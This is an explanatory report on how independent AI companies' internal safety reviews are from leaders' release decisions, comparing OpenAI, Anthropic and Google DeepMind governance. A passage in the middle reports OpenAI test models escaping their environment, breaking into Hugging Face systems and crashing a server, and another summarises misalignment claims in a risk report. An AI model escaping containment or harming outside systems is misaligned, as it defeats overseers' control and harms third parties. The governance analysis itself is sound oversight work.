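# Independence of Internal Safety Assessments from Leadership Decisions at AI Companies

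## What independent safety review means inside an AI company

An internal safety assessment is an AI company's written judgement of how dangerous one of its models is and whether the protections around it are good enough. The most important assessments come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Employees at these companies test a new model and write up its risks, and the company's leaders decide whether to release it.

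Safety assessors inside an AI company work for the people whose plans they may have to upset, and those people are under pressure from waiting customers and close competitors. A favourable assessment may mean that the assessors looked hard and found little to worry about, or that the leaders had already decided to release the model and wanted a document to support the decision. In this report, "supporting analysis" means analysis written to back a decision already made. On paper, it can look exactly like a real assessment.

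### The path from a trained model to a public release

Many of these companies have published rules for the decision. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Nine also state conditions under which the company would hold back a release, and eight do the same for further development. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow such a policy.

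OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the process step by step, starting with tests in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Staff run automated tests on each model the framework covers. For each test, they set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. If the automated results are inconclusive, the company can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

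The results go into a Capabilities Report, which staff send to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body that reviews risk reports and makes recommendations. The group weighs both the scores and how sound the tests were, then concludes that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or asks for more evidence. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report covering how severe harm could occur, the protections against each path to harm, how well those protections work, the remaining risk and the gaps in the information. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for further testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose different conditions.

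The review group's recommendation goes to leadership, which at OpenAI means the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. Leadership makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk, though the board can reverse the outcome. A board committee oversees the process. The last step is publication, usually in a system card, the public report on a model's tests and safeguards that a developer issues with a release. For major releases, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its testing, the results in each area and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact or summarise.

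An AI model can do a good deal of work inside a company before any customer sees it, so a safety assessment completed just before the public launch may come late. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports that cover its models together and explain whether it thinks the benefits of training and deploying them justify the risks. In the August *Risk Report* (2026), the part on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. After these claims, the report lists limitations,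 describes the review before internal deployment, and includes a section in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment.

### To make, to inform or to support a decision

Business researchers identified this problem well before AI companies faced it. In 2010, Peter Tingling and Michael Brydon named it "decision-based evidence making" in *Is Decision-Based Evidence Making Necessarily Bad?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They distinguished three uses of evidence. It can *make* a decision, when the choice follows directly from the analysis; *inform* a decision, as one input alongside experience, bargaining and instinct; or *support* a decision, when the analysis came after the choice.

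One of Tingling and Brydon's cases is a large North American financial institution that was considering changing its e-mail system. It had already reviewed the market twice and been advised both times to stay with its existing supplier. But the head of a small, profitable and influential division wanted to switch, because the other system worked better with a specialised tool that only his division used. Anyone who took on a further review would have known what he hoped to read. Tingling and Brydon warn that subordinates shape evidence to fit what they think their leaders expect, and that managers often don't notice.

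All three uses of evidence occur in release decisions. A rule that no model above a given threshold is released without stronger safeguards is meant to make the evidence determine the decision. The SAG's recommendation informs the decision, since leadership remains free to decide otherwise. A memo that staff write after the chief executive has decided to launch supports a decision already made.

Tingling and Brydon argue, roughly, that producing evidence to support a decision already made is sometimes acceptable. Managers sometimes have good reasons for a choice that the available data don't capture, and they still have to explain the choice to other people. One of their examples is a chair that succeeded although the research had counted against it. In such cases, supporting evidence is tolerable if the managers know that this is what they are producing. It does damage when they mistakenly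 believe their process is evidence-based.

Some readers thought even this too strict. Charles Green, who works with professional-services firms, commented that decision-based evidence making is more common, and more often right, than the article allows, because good leaders act on principles and judgement that no analysis fully captures. That may well be true of decisions about e-mail systems and chairs, but it applies poorly to frontier models. Such judgement comes from long experience with similar cases, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) points out that dangerous abilities can appear in a new model unpredictably and without anyone noticing. A chief executive has less experience to draw on when judging a model unlike any earlier one, and a company that commissions only supporting analysis loses its best chance of finding out that the chief executive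 was wrong.

### A working definition of independence

An assessment is independent of a leadership decision if it meets two conditions. First, if the facts about the model had been worse, the same people working in the same way would have written a less favorable report. Second, that report would have reached the decision-makers while they could still change course, and they would have treated it as a reason to do so, though not necessarily a decisive one.

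Walter Blass, another reader of Tingling and Brydon's article, described a case in which the analysts were free to reach their own conclusion but the decision had already been made. In 1983 his strategic planning group at AT&T studied the purchase of a telecommunications business from Philips and warned management of serious risks. A "messenger" from inside the company then advised him to go along, since the vice-chairman was known to favour the deal and Blass would otherwise lose any chance of promotion. He refused. The purchase went ahead and, by his account, lost a great deal of money. Blass is recalling his own good judgement, so his account calls for some caution, but it illustrates the mechanism well.

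There is some evidence that safety review has been heard at an AI company. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models and had on many other occasions asked for more information before its final review. The two requests show that the committee could ask for a delay, but not how often it should have done so.

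An older definition, from corporate governance, judges independence by a team's place in the organisation. Schuett describes the Three Lines Model, a common scheme for dividing up responsibility for risk. The people who build and sell the product form the first line and own its risks. Specialists who assist and challenge them form the second. The third is internal audit, which checks the company's risk management, is separate from senior management and reports to the board. The great advantage of this definition is that anyone with an organisation chart can check it. But Schuett warns that senior management can capture internal audit, and some teams that answer directly to the chief executive write frankly because the chief executive wants to know. A team's place on the chart is therefore good but not conclusive evidence about its independence.

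Independence is also different from accuracy. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against bioweapons requests had not been running on a large body of exchanges with contractors, and that it downgraded its own verdict from February. Reviewers who don't know that a filter is off will overrate the protection, even if nobody is pressuring them. Conversely, if a chief executive orders reviewers to declare a harmless model safe, their report will be correct but worthless as evidence.

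Agreement with leadership does not count against a review body. If most models are safe enough to release, honest reviewers will approve most of them. Reviewers who never say no would also produce a long run of approvals, so an outsider can learn little from the number of approvals alone.

Openly arguing that a system is safe is legitimate, but it is different from independent review. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adopted the idea as a goal in September 2026, while conceding that such rigour is hard to reach with AI. Readers of a safety case know that it argues for a conclusion. Anthropic likewise recommends requiring developers to make "a strong argument" for safety, and adds that it would probably be best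 for third parties to judge whether the argument is adequate. A problem arises when a company uses the same document as both the argument for safety and the judgment of whether that argument is adequate.

Independence matters more as test results become less conclusive. When a score falls far below a threshold, it hardly matters who interprets it. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An assessment that relies more on judgement can be more easily influenced by what the person who requested it wants.

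### The same memo, written twice

Suppose a review team sends leadership a two-page memo recommending a model's release. The team reports that the model scored below the threshold for biological risk and that the safeguards stopped nearly every attack the testers tried, though some doubt remains about very long conversations.

In one version of events, the team received the model five weeks before anyone had set a launch date. Its members wrote down beforehand which results would lead them to say no. One tester thought the model had crossed the threshold, so the team ran another experiment to check, and she changed her mind. Leadership made no promises to customers until the memo arrived.

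In the other version, the chief executive had already promised the model to a large customer for the following Tuesday. A vice-president picked two people to write a memo confirming that the model was ready. The tester who had doubts was busy on another project. When a draft included a stronger warning, the writers were asked to soften it. The model happened to be below the threshold, so every sentence in the memo was true.

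The two memos are word for word the same, but they differ in their history: who asked whom for what, when they asked, and what would have happened to a different answer.

The second history also shows the five points at which dependence can enter an assessment: the choice of reviewers, the question put to them, the evidence, the conclusion and publication. The choice of reviewers comes first because a leader who picks agreeable people may never need to pressure them. The question comes next. Asking "Is this model safe enough to release?" leads to a different inquiry from asking "What do we need in place by Tuesday?" A subtler change is to ask how much danger a model adds to a world that already contains its rivals, instead of how dangerous it is, since the same model can look alarming under one question and harmless under the other. Comparison with rivals is legitimate, and OpenAI has its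 reviewers take other companies' models into account. Anthropic treats such comparisons with extra care. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a decision to proceed that rests partly on one requires approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

The choice of evidence leaves a lot of room for pressure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists sources for risk assessments that include model tests, outside research, literature reviews, market analyses, expert opinion and experience with earlier models. Somebody has to choose among these and decide when there is enough evidence. Pressure is crudest when it targets the conclusion, as with the softened draft or the messenger at AT&T. The last stage is publication, where a company can spoil an honest internal report by leaving out the doubts.

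Independence lost early in a review is hard to recover later. If someone else has selected the evidence to please leadership, reviewers who reach their conclusion freely will still produce analysis that supports leadership's position, and they may not know it.

### Why outsiders depend on these documents

Few people outside an AI company can examine its frontier models before release. The US government asks companies to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, but it does not plan to publish the details of its assessment framework, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models early under voluntary agreements, and its access can lapse. In September 2026, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1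 model. The following month, the British AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't count on any arrangement being permanent, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Before they start using a model, customers, legislators and independent researchers must rely mostly on its system card or risk report, which the company publishes to explain its own decision. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but that it is uncertain how well the frameworks work in practice.

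The companies can also rewrite the rules. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and had revised the new version four times by July. Some of those changes tightened oversight. For example, the 29 April revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of Risk Reports. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February version is a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can alter it at any time, and that outsiders are therefore left to rely on trust.

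## Who appoints the reviewers and who makes the final decision

American bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical review of the quantitative models that banks use to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. A bank that trusts a faulty model can lose a great deal of money, and the people who built the model are badly placed to find the fault. In its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve described effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

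Reviewers can lack incentive, knowledge or authority even when they have the other two. At a bank, reviewers who work for the person who built a model may be skilled but have little reason to look for flaws. An outside professor may have good reason to look but not know how the bank uses the model. And a reviewer who finds a serious flaw achieves nothing if the trading desk can ignore the memo.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge nearly intact. Reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to effect change. But the regulators have made the guidance gentler, and will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider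 too new and fast-moving.

So the guidance doesn't bind any AI company, but it is still a good standard for judging them because it breaks a vague concern about independence into specific things a reader can look up. Reviewers' incentives depend partly on who appoints them and who can remove them. Their influence depends on who makes the final decision, who can block it, and who hears about a disagreement. Their competence is harder to judge from written rules, but it is probably the smallest concern at companies that employ many of the people best able to test their models.

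The regulators consider the quality of a review to depend more on its rigour and effectiveness than on the structure of the bank's risk function. Published rules can therefore show what a reviewer risks by objecting, but not whether she would object despite that risk.

### The Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI

An appendix to OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework describes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as a group of leaders from across the company, so its members presumably have other jobs there. Leadership appoints all of them for one-year terms and also picks the chair. It may reappoint people to maintain continuity while still bringing in fresh perspectives, and OpenAI expects the post of chair to rotate. The chair makes any decisions the group needs to make.

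Some of the group's powers are easy to overlook because they come early. Its members review and approve the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how an AI model might lead to severe harm. In doubtful cases, they also make the final decision on whether the framework covers a model. If they treat a seemingly modest update as a new model, they can force tests that a team had hoped to skip. They can also ask outside experts for an opinion.

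The SAG has less authority at the end of the process, because its recommendation doesn't bind leadership. OpenAI says leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, so the SAG cannot "filibuster". Leadership controls the resources for the work and decides on the SAG's recommended changes to the framework.

Incentives are the weakest point by the bank supervisors' standard. A member who opposes a launch may later need the same chief executive's goodwill to keep her seat, and she has to keep working with the colleagues whose product she held up. OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating severe risks. That is sensible advice, but it also reminds members that a refusal has downsides. Many people would speak up anyway, but the appendix does little to make it easier for them, since leadership fills every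 seat and OpenAI sets no limit on leadership's power to remove members.

The rules also leave a gap in OpenAI's central promise, which is not to deploy a model that has reached its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The SAG is responsible for assessing whether they do, but leadership can accept residual risk. If the SAG found the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive disagreed, he could release the model and maintain that he had kept the promise, because his judgement is final. The promise would then mean little more than that the chief executive thought the model safe enough.

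### New practices and an old rulebook

OpenAI changed its practice in 2026 faster than it changed its rules. In August it called its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In September it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

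OpenAI's new safety reviews between research, staff use and release address a weakness in the older process, which concentrated on deployment. But the wording on who reviews the decisions has become looser. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG reviews every deployment within its scope. In November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, the safety committee of the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this lets a model advance without SAG review. The "may" could be a drafting accident, or it could reflect the number of decisions now required, since no committee can look at all of them.

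Campaigners at Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, although the company promises to review it at least once a year. That version predates the company's restructuring, so it reflects neither the existence of two OpenAI entities nor the SSC's power to stop a deployment. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework.

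OpenAI published a second rulebook, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, for certain risks, to models in internal use. Not For Private Gain points out that this rulebook lacks the passages that make the SAG responsible for approving threat models and judging thresholds and safeguards. The omission matters because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the second rulebook. The SAG's main responsibilities therefore appear to rest on a voluntary document that leadership can change.

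### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. He left it that September, when the company announced that the committee would oversee management independently. Its members were then Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer.

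The SSC's powers grew in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. The SSC became a committee of the nonprofit's board. Under the agreements, it can require the company to reduce risks, even by halting a release, and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. When the company's own directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

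Few review bodies inside a company have that much formal influence. The scope of that influence is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. A narrow reading might cover a launch but not the decision to keep a risky test running.

The directors' incentives are also mixed. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sits on the board of the company whose releases they may have to stop. The agreements called for a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026. As of September, OpenAI had not named one, and the two directors it appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards. Vélez and Vince each run a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer.

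Overlap is useful because a director who attends the company's board meetings knows its plans. Altman is the only director who works in management, so most of the board is independent by the usual corporate test, which is whether directors depend on the chief executive. But for a release decision, it matters as much whether directors would lose from a delay, and a director who also has a duty to help the company prosper is in an awkward position.

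The committee may also lack staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Without staff, members must rely largely on what the company's employees send them. They have the right to request more information, but they need to know what to ask for.

However, Kolter gave a more favorable account in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. He said that besides the two formal requests for a delay, the committee's questions before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. The informal delays may be the more encouraging part of his testimony, because if a request for data is enough to hold up a launch, the committee has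 routine influence that it can use without a confrontation.

The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Leadership may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked for delays only when they caused little disruption, for instance on a model with no fixed launch date. To tell which, an outsider would need to know which models Kolter meant, how long they were delayed and whether anything about them changed, but none of that is public.

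### Decisions below the committee's level

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's responders traced suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The campaigners could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier containment failures.

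Continuing the test was a safety decision that turned out badly, but nobody was proposing a release at the time. The power to halt a launch cannot prevent a mistake that staff make weeks before a launch is considered. OpenAI now requires a review between stages, but this only partly helps because the test took place within a stage.

Testimony in the same lawsuit suggests that directors had trouble getting information before the present committee existed. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that Tasha McCauley, a former director, said by video that the board had lacked "a high degree of confidence" that it was informed. She was on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, and he returned within a week. Musk's lawyers played her testimony to argue that Altman had kept the board from doing its job, so it is one side's evidence. Even directors with the power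 to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to judge a launch if they learn of it late or only in outline.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI and left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two safety teams, testified about an earlier internal body, the Deployment Safety Board. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model in question posed a huge risk, but she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

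Her point about precedent deserves more weight than it may have received in a trial about other things. If a company skips a review because a model seems obviously harmless, someone has judged it harmless without the review. That person will often be right, but employees then learn that they can skip the review when the answer seems clear, and those most eager to launch will tend to think it is.

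In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under one executive. Days before the Hugging Face attack, the company's head of safety systems had announced his departure. Bank supervisors would scrutinise such a merger, since their current guidance lists misaligned incentives between the group that develops a model and the group that validates it as a typical conflict of interest. An executive who runs both has to weigh a safety objection against a research deadline she is also responsible for, and may settle the matter before it reaches the SAG or the chief executive.

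There is also a reasonable case for the merger. The dangerous events of that summer happened during research, and safety staff outside the research organisation may hear of such events late. Inside it, they could know more and have a better chance of changing an experiment. In the supervisors' terms, the merger may raise competence and influence but weaken incentives. Much depends on whether members of the SAG now report to the same executive, because a second opinion is worth less when it comes from the same chain of command.

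### Anthropic's two signatures

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, the company's experts draft a Risk Report and collect criticism of it from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Together they make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it.

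The officer's listed duties include approving such decisions, so on a plain reading the chief executive needs the officer's agreement. That would give one member of staff something close to a veto. Anthropic doesn't spell out what happens if the two disagree, or say in the policy who appoints the officer and who can remove them. If the chief executive can do both, the strength of this check depends largely on whether the officer is willing to lose the job by refusing.

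The same officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it, oversees the resources for it and receives reports of breaches. These duties give the officer knowledge and standing that a part-time reviewer would struggle to match. In October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who would be hard for a chief executive to ignore. But a co-founder has a large stake in the company's success, and an officer who has helped to run the safety programme all year is partly judging their own work when they review the Risk Report.

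After the two executives approve a report, they must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. At least 200 employees must also receive the full report. Including the criticism is a good feature of the rules because it lets directors ask why it was rejected. If they saw only a polished report, they may not suspect that anyone had objected. The drawback is that the board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it.

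The exception is a report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals, which the board and the Trust must both approve. GovAI notes that such a report lets the company signal that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high even while it decides to proceed. That is a remarkable thing for a company to say, so it makes sense to require more than two signatures. But the exception also means that the executives' description of their reasoning determines who must approve the report. They could avoid the extra approval by arguing that the risk is low in absolute terms, so someone has to check that claim too.

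Anthropic protects its rules somewhat better than OpenAI does. The chief executive and the officer can propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. Since April 2026, the Trust has also had to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its Risk Reports. Apart from the Trust's role in choosing directors, this is the clearest case at either company of people outside management having a say in who reviews.

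### Google DeepMind and the other large developers

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model whose test results reach an early-warning "alert threshold" triggers a response plan, which company committees must review and approve. The examples Google gave were two Google DeepMind bodies, the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's own Trust and Compliance Council. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its reviews of safety cases to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

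Approval is stronger than a recommendation, so a council could seemingly hold up the plan by withholding it. But the company named the councils as examples and joined them with "and/or", so it is unclear which one has to agree. The February 2025 framework also did not specify who appoints the councils' members, which matters because executives who run the products would be a very different check from safety researchers. Nor did it specify what happens if a senior executive wants to go ahead without the councils.

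Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, receive the test results and a recommendation and make the decision. Under Meta's rules from the same month, a leadership team can approve a release, ask for more tests or require further protections. In August 2025, xAI planned to name "risk owners", employees responsible for particular risks. METR lists internal and external oversight among the elements that recur in these policies but stresses that each policy is different. Companies' safety grades also differ. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies on safety in general, failed xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral.

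| Developer and rules | Who appoints the reviewers | Who makes the final decision | Who can block it | Who learns of an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: framework of April 2025 and restructuring agreements of October 2025 | Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair for one-year terms | The chief executive or a person he names | The SSC can halt a release and the board can reverse a decision; the SAG can do neither | The SSC can demand reports; employees can request a summary of the SAG's recommendation |
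| Anthropic: policy of July 2026 | Not stated for the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive and the officer together | Apparently either of the two; also the board and the Trust when comparison with rivals plays a major role | The board and the Trust receive the decision and the internal criticism afterwards |
| Google DeepMind: framework of February 2025 | Not stated | Corporate councils approve the response plan | The councils, by withholding approval | Not stated |

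The last column matters because a chief executive who overrules reviewers in private risks only annoying them. If the board hears of it the same day, with the reviewers' reasons attached, the chief executive has to be ready to justify the decision. OpenAI gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and the right to ask for reports, but the 2025 appendix doesn't require leadership to tell the committee when it has gone against the SAG.

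### Whether reviewers should have a veto

The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The group's recommendations would then be binding, and OpenAI could not release a model that the group considered inadequately protected.

The proposal would close the gap in OpenAI's central promise, because the person who wants to launch would no longer decide whether the safeguards suffice. It might also help the chief executive, since investors and large customers gain little by pressing a leader who has no power to approve a launch. Reviewers who know that their refusal cannot be overruled also have more reason to spend another week looking for a flaw.

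Defenders of the present rule reply that one accountable person has to make the decision. The SAG assesses severe risks in a few areas and isn't responsible for the company's finances or for what the world loses if a useful model is delayed. A group that is blamed for a disaster but gets no credit for a successful launch will tend to be too cautious, and nobody can vote it out. Anthropic makes the related argument that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. A chief executive can weigh that risk, while a review group with a narrow remit might not.

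This reply is weaker than it looks. A veto over release doesn't let the reviewers release anything themselves, so the chief executive remains fully accountable for every model that goes out. The company gives up only one person's ability to launch a model alone. Anthropic appears to have given that up already by requiring two signatures, and it still releases models. The SAG also already considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges safeguards, so the argument about rivals is not new to it.

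OpenAI's worry about a filibuster is fair, because a group that fails to meet should not be able to hold up a release forever. The company could prevent this by giving the group a deadline, after which silence counts as consent or the matter goes to the SSC. Letting leadership decide without the group at any time goes much further than the problem requires.

The objection about appointments is more serious. A chief executive who can ignore advice has little reason to fear a blunt adviser, and may even want one. But if the adviser can stop a launch, choosing the adviser becomes a commercial decision, which leadership makes again every year. Leadership can then weaken the review just by preferring, among several qualified people, those with a reputation for being practical.

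Suppose reviewers who can only advise would object to a share c of unsafe models, and leadership heeds a share h of those objections. Their advice then stops a share c × h of unsafe models. Suppose reviewers with a veto would object to a share v. All of their objections succeed, so a veto stops more unsafe models than advice only if v is greater than c × h.

Suppose that frank advisers would object to eight out of ten unsafe models and that leadership listens half the time, so their advice stops four. If giving reviewers a veto leads to milder appointments, and the new reviewers object to only three, the company becomes less safe even though its rules look stricter. If they object to six, the veto is a clear gain. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies can supply real ones. There is no public count of how often OpenAI's leadership has overruled the SAG. If it almost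 never does, a veto would add little and could still lead to milder appointments. The case for a veto is strongest where leaders often overrule their reviewers, but those leaders would also have the most reason to appoint reviewers who object less.

The calculation leaves out safe models that reviewers would block by mistake, which a veto is likely to make more common. It also assumes that leadership appoints the reviewers, though this could change. If the SSC appointed the SAG's members, for longer terms and with removal only for a stated cause, leadership could no longer respond to a veto by picking more lenient reviewers. The order of reform matters because moving the appointments to the board would do some good even if the group remained advisory, while a veto under the present appointment rules could easily do none. The board would also have to protect the change, because leadership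 now has the final say on the framework and could withdraw a veto it had granted.

A middle course would leave ordinary cases to the chief executive, but an objection from the SAG would suspend the release until the SSC had read the group's reasons and confirmed or lifted the objection. The committee can already halt a launch, so this would give it no new power. It would ensure that the committee heard of the dispute in time, which depends more on goodwill than any other part of the present arrangement. The bank supervisors accept that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before the review is complete, but they then expect it to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider limits on its use. In urgent cases, an AI company could do the same with a release to a small group of customers.

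The suspension's effectiveness would depend on the committee. Part-time directors without their own staff, most of whom also sit on the company's board, would often be tempted to lift the objection. They would at least have to do so knowingly, and a reviewer deciding whether to object would know that someone other than the chief executive would read her reasons.

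## How an option paper can settle the choice before leaders read it

Leaders who make the final decision on a model seldom draw up the options themselves. In most large organisations, staff write an option paper, which sets out the courses of action open to leadership and usually recommends one. The writer has a lot of influence over the result, because a busy executive rarely picks something that isn't on the list. In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), Henry Kissinger joked that officials liked to leave a president one real choice and put it in the middle, the perfect set being nuclear war, the present policy and surrender.

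So even when an AI company has frank reviewers and a board with the power to halt a launch, its leaders can still be choosing from a list of options written by someone who already had an answer in mind.

### From the request to the leader's desk

AI companies seem to publish little about how they write option papers, but the process in governments and large firms is familiar and usually begins with a request. If the head of product asks staff how to launch a model on 15 October, the option of not releasing it drops out without anyone having argued against it. She need not intend this, since planning launches is her job. American environmental law guards against the same omission by having federal agencies consider what would happen if they did nothing.

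A drafter then chooses the options, puts them in order and decides which downsides to count. The finance team can tell the drafter what a week's delay costs in lost subscriptions, and the sales team knows which customers are waiting. Probably no department forecasts the harm from a misused model. The paper therefore gives a dollar figure for delay and an adjective, often "low" or "manageable", for the risk of release. Leaders will find the dollar figure more reliable, though it may only be easier to calculate.

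Colleagues in safety, security, law and policy may have two days to comment on the draft. They can correct sentences, but it is late to propose another course of action, and the drafter decides which comments to accept. A reviewer who thinks the company should wait a month may find her objection reduced to a clause about "continued monitoring" under the option she opposed.

A deputy or chief of staff often reads the paper before the chief executive does, and may ask the drafter to recommend something the chief executive will accept. This saves a meeting and avoids an awkward surprise, but the chief executive then in effect approves his own view instead of the drafter's. It also makes the record misleading, because a company that clears every recommendation in advance will have no overrides to report, however often the reviewers privately disagreed.

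### What a bad option does to its neighbour

An option that hardly anyone would choose can still change what people choose. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed this in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982) by having students choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described by two features. The basic choice was between two options that were each better on one feature. For example, one restaurant might have five stars for food and be 25 minutes away, while another has three stars and is five minutes away. The researchers then added an option that was plainly worse than one of the pair but not the other. A four-star restaurant 35 minutes away fits this description because it is farther away and has worse food than the five-star restaurant, but has better food than the three-star one.

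Few students chose the added option, but its presence shifted roughly ten percentage points of choices, on average, towards the option that beat it. Under most theories of choice at the time, adding an item to a menu should never make an existing item more popular. Researchers now call this the attraction effect.

Kissinger's joke relies on a different effect, since surrender is not just a worse version of the present policy. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Itamar Simonson found that options gain support when they lie between two extremes. He also found that this effect and the attraction effect tended to be stronger when people expected to justify their choice to others. Chief executives usually expect to do so, and a middle course is easy to defend to a board.

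These effects probably matter less for release decisions than their fame suggests. *The Limits of Attraction* (Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin, 2014) found the attraction effect when options were described with numbers, but rarely when people saw pictures or tried the products. An option paper also reduces choices to a few numbers, which is close to the conditions in which the effect appears. But chief executives often have strong preferences already, which should make them harder to sway than students choosing a beer. A missing option is the bigger danger, because even a well-informed reader can't choose it unless she thinks of it herself.

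### Making sure someone argues the other side

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the Stanford political scientist Alexander George proposed that American presidents turn the quarrels among their officials into an organised debate. The president would make sure that every serious option had an advocate, and would make up for differences in the advocates' resources, such as staff, information and skill in argument. He would also watch for "malfunctions" in the process. Anyone who has worked on option papers would recognise some of the malfunctions George listed: advisers settle their differences among themselves and bring the president a unanimous recommendation, nobody speaks for an unpopular option, or only an option's supporters examine the assumptions behind it.

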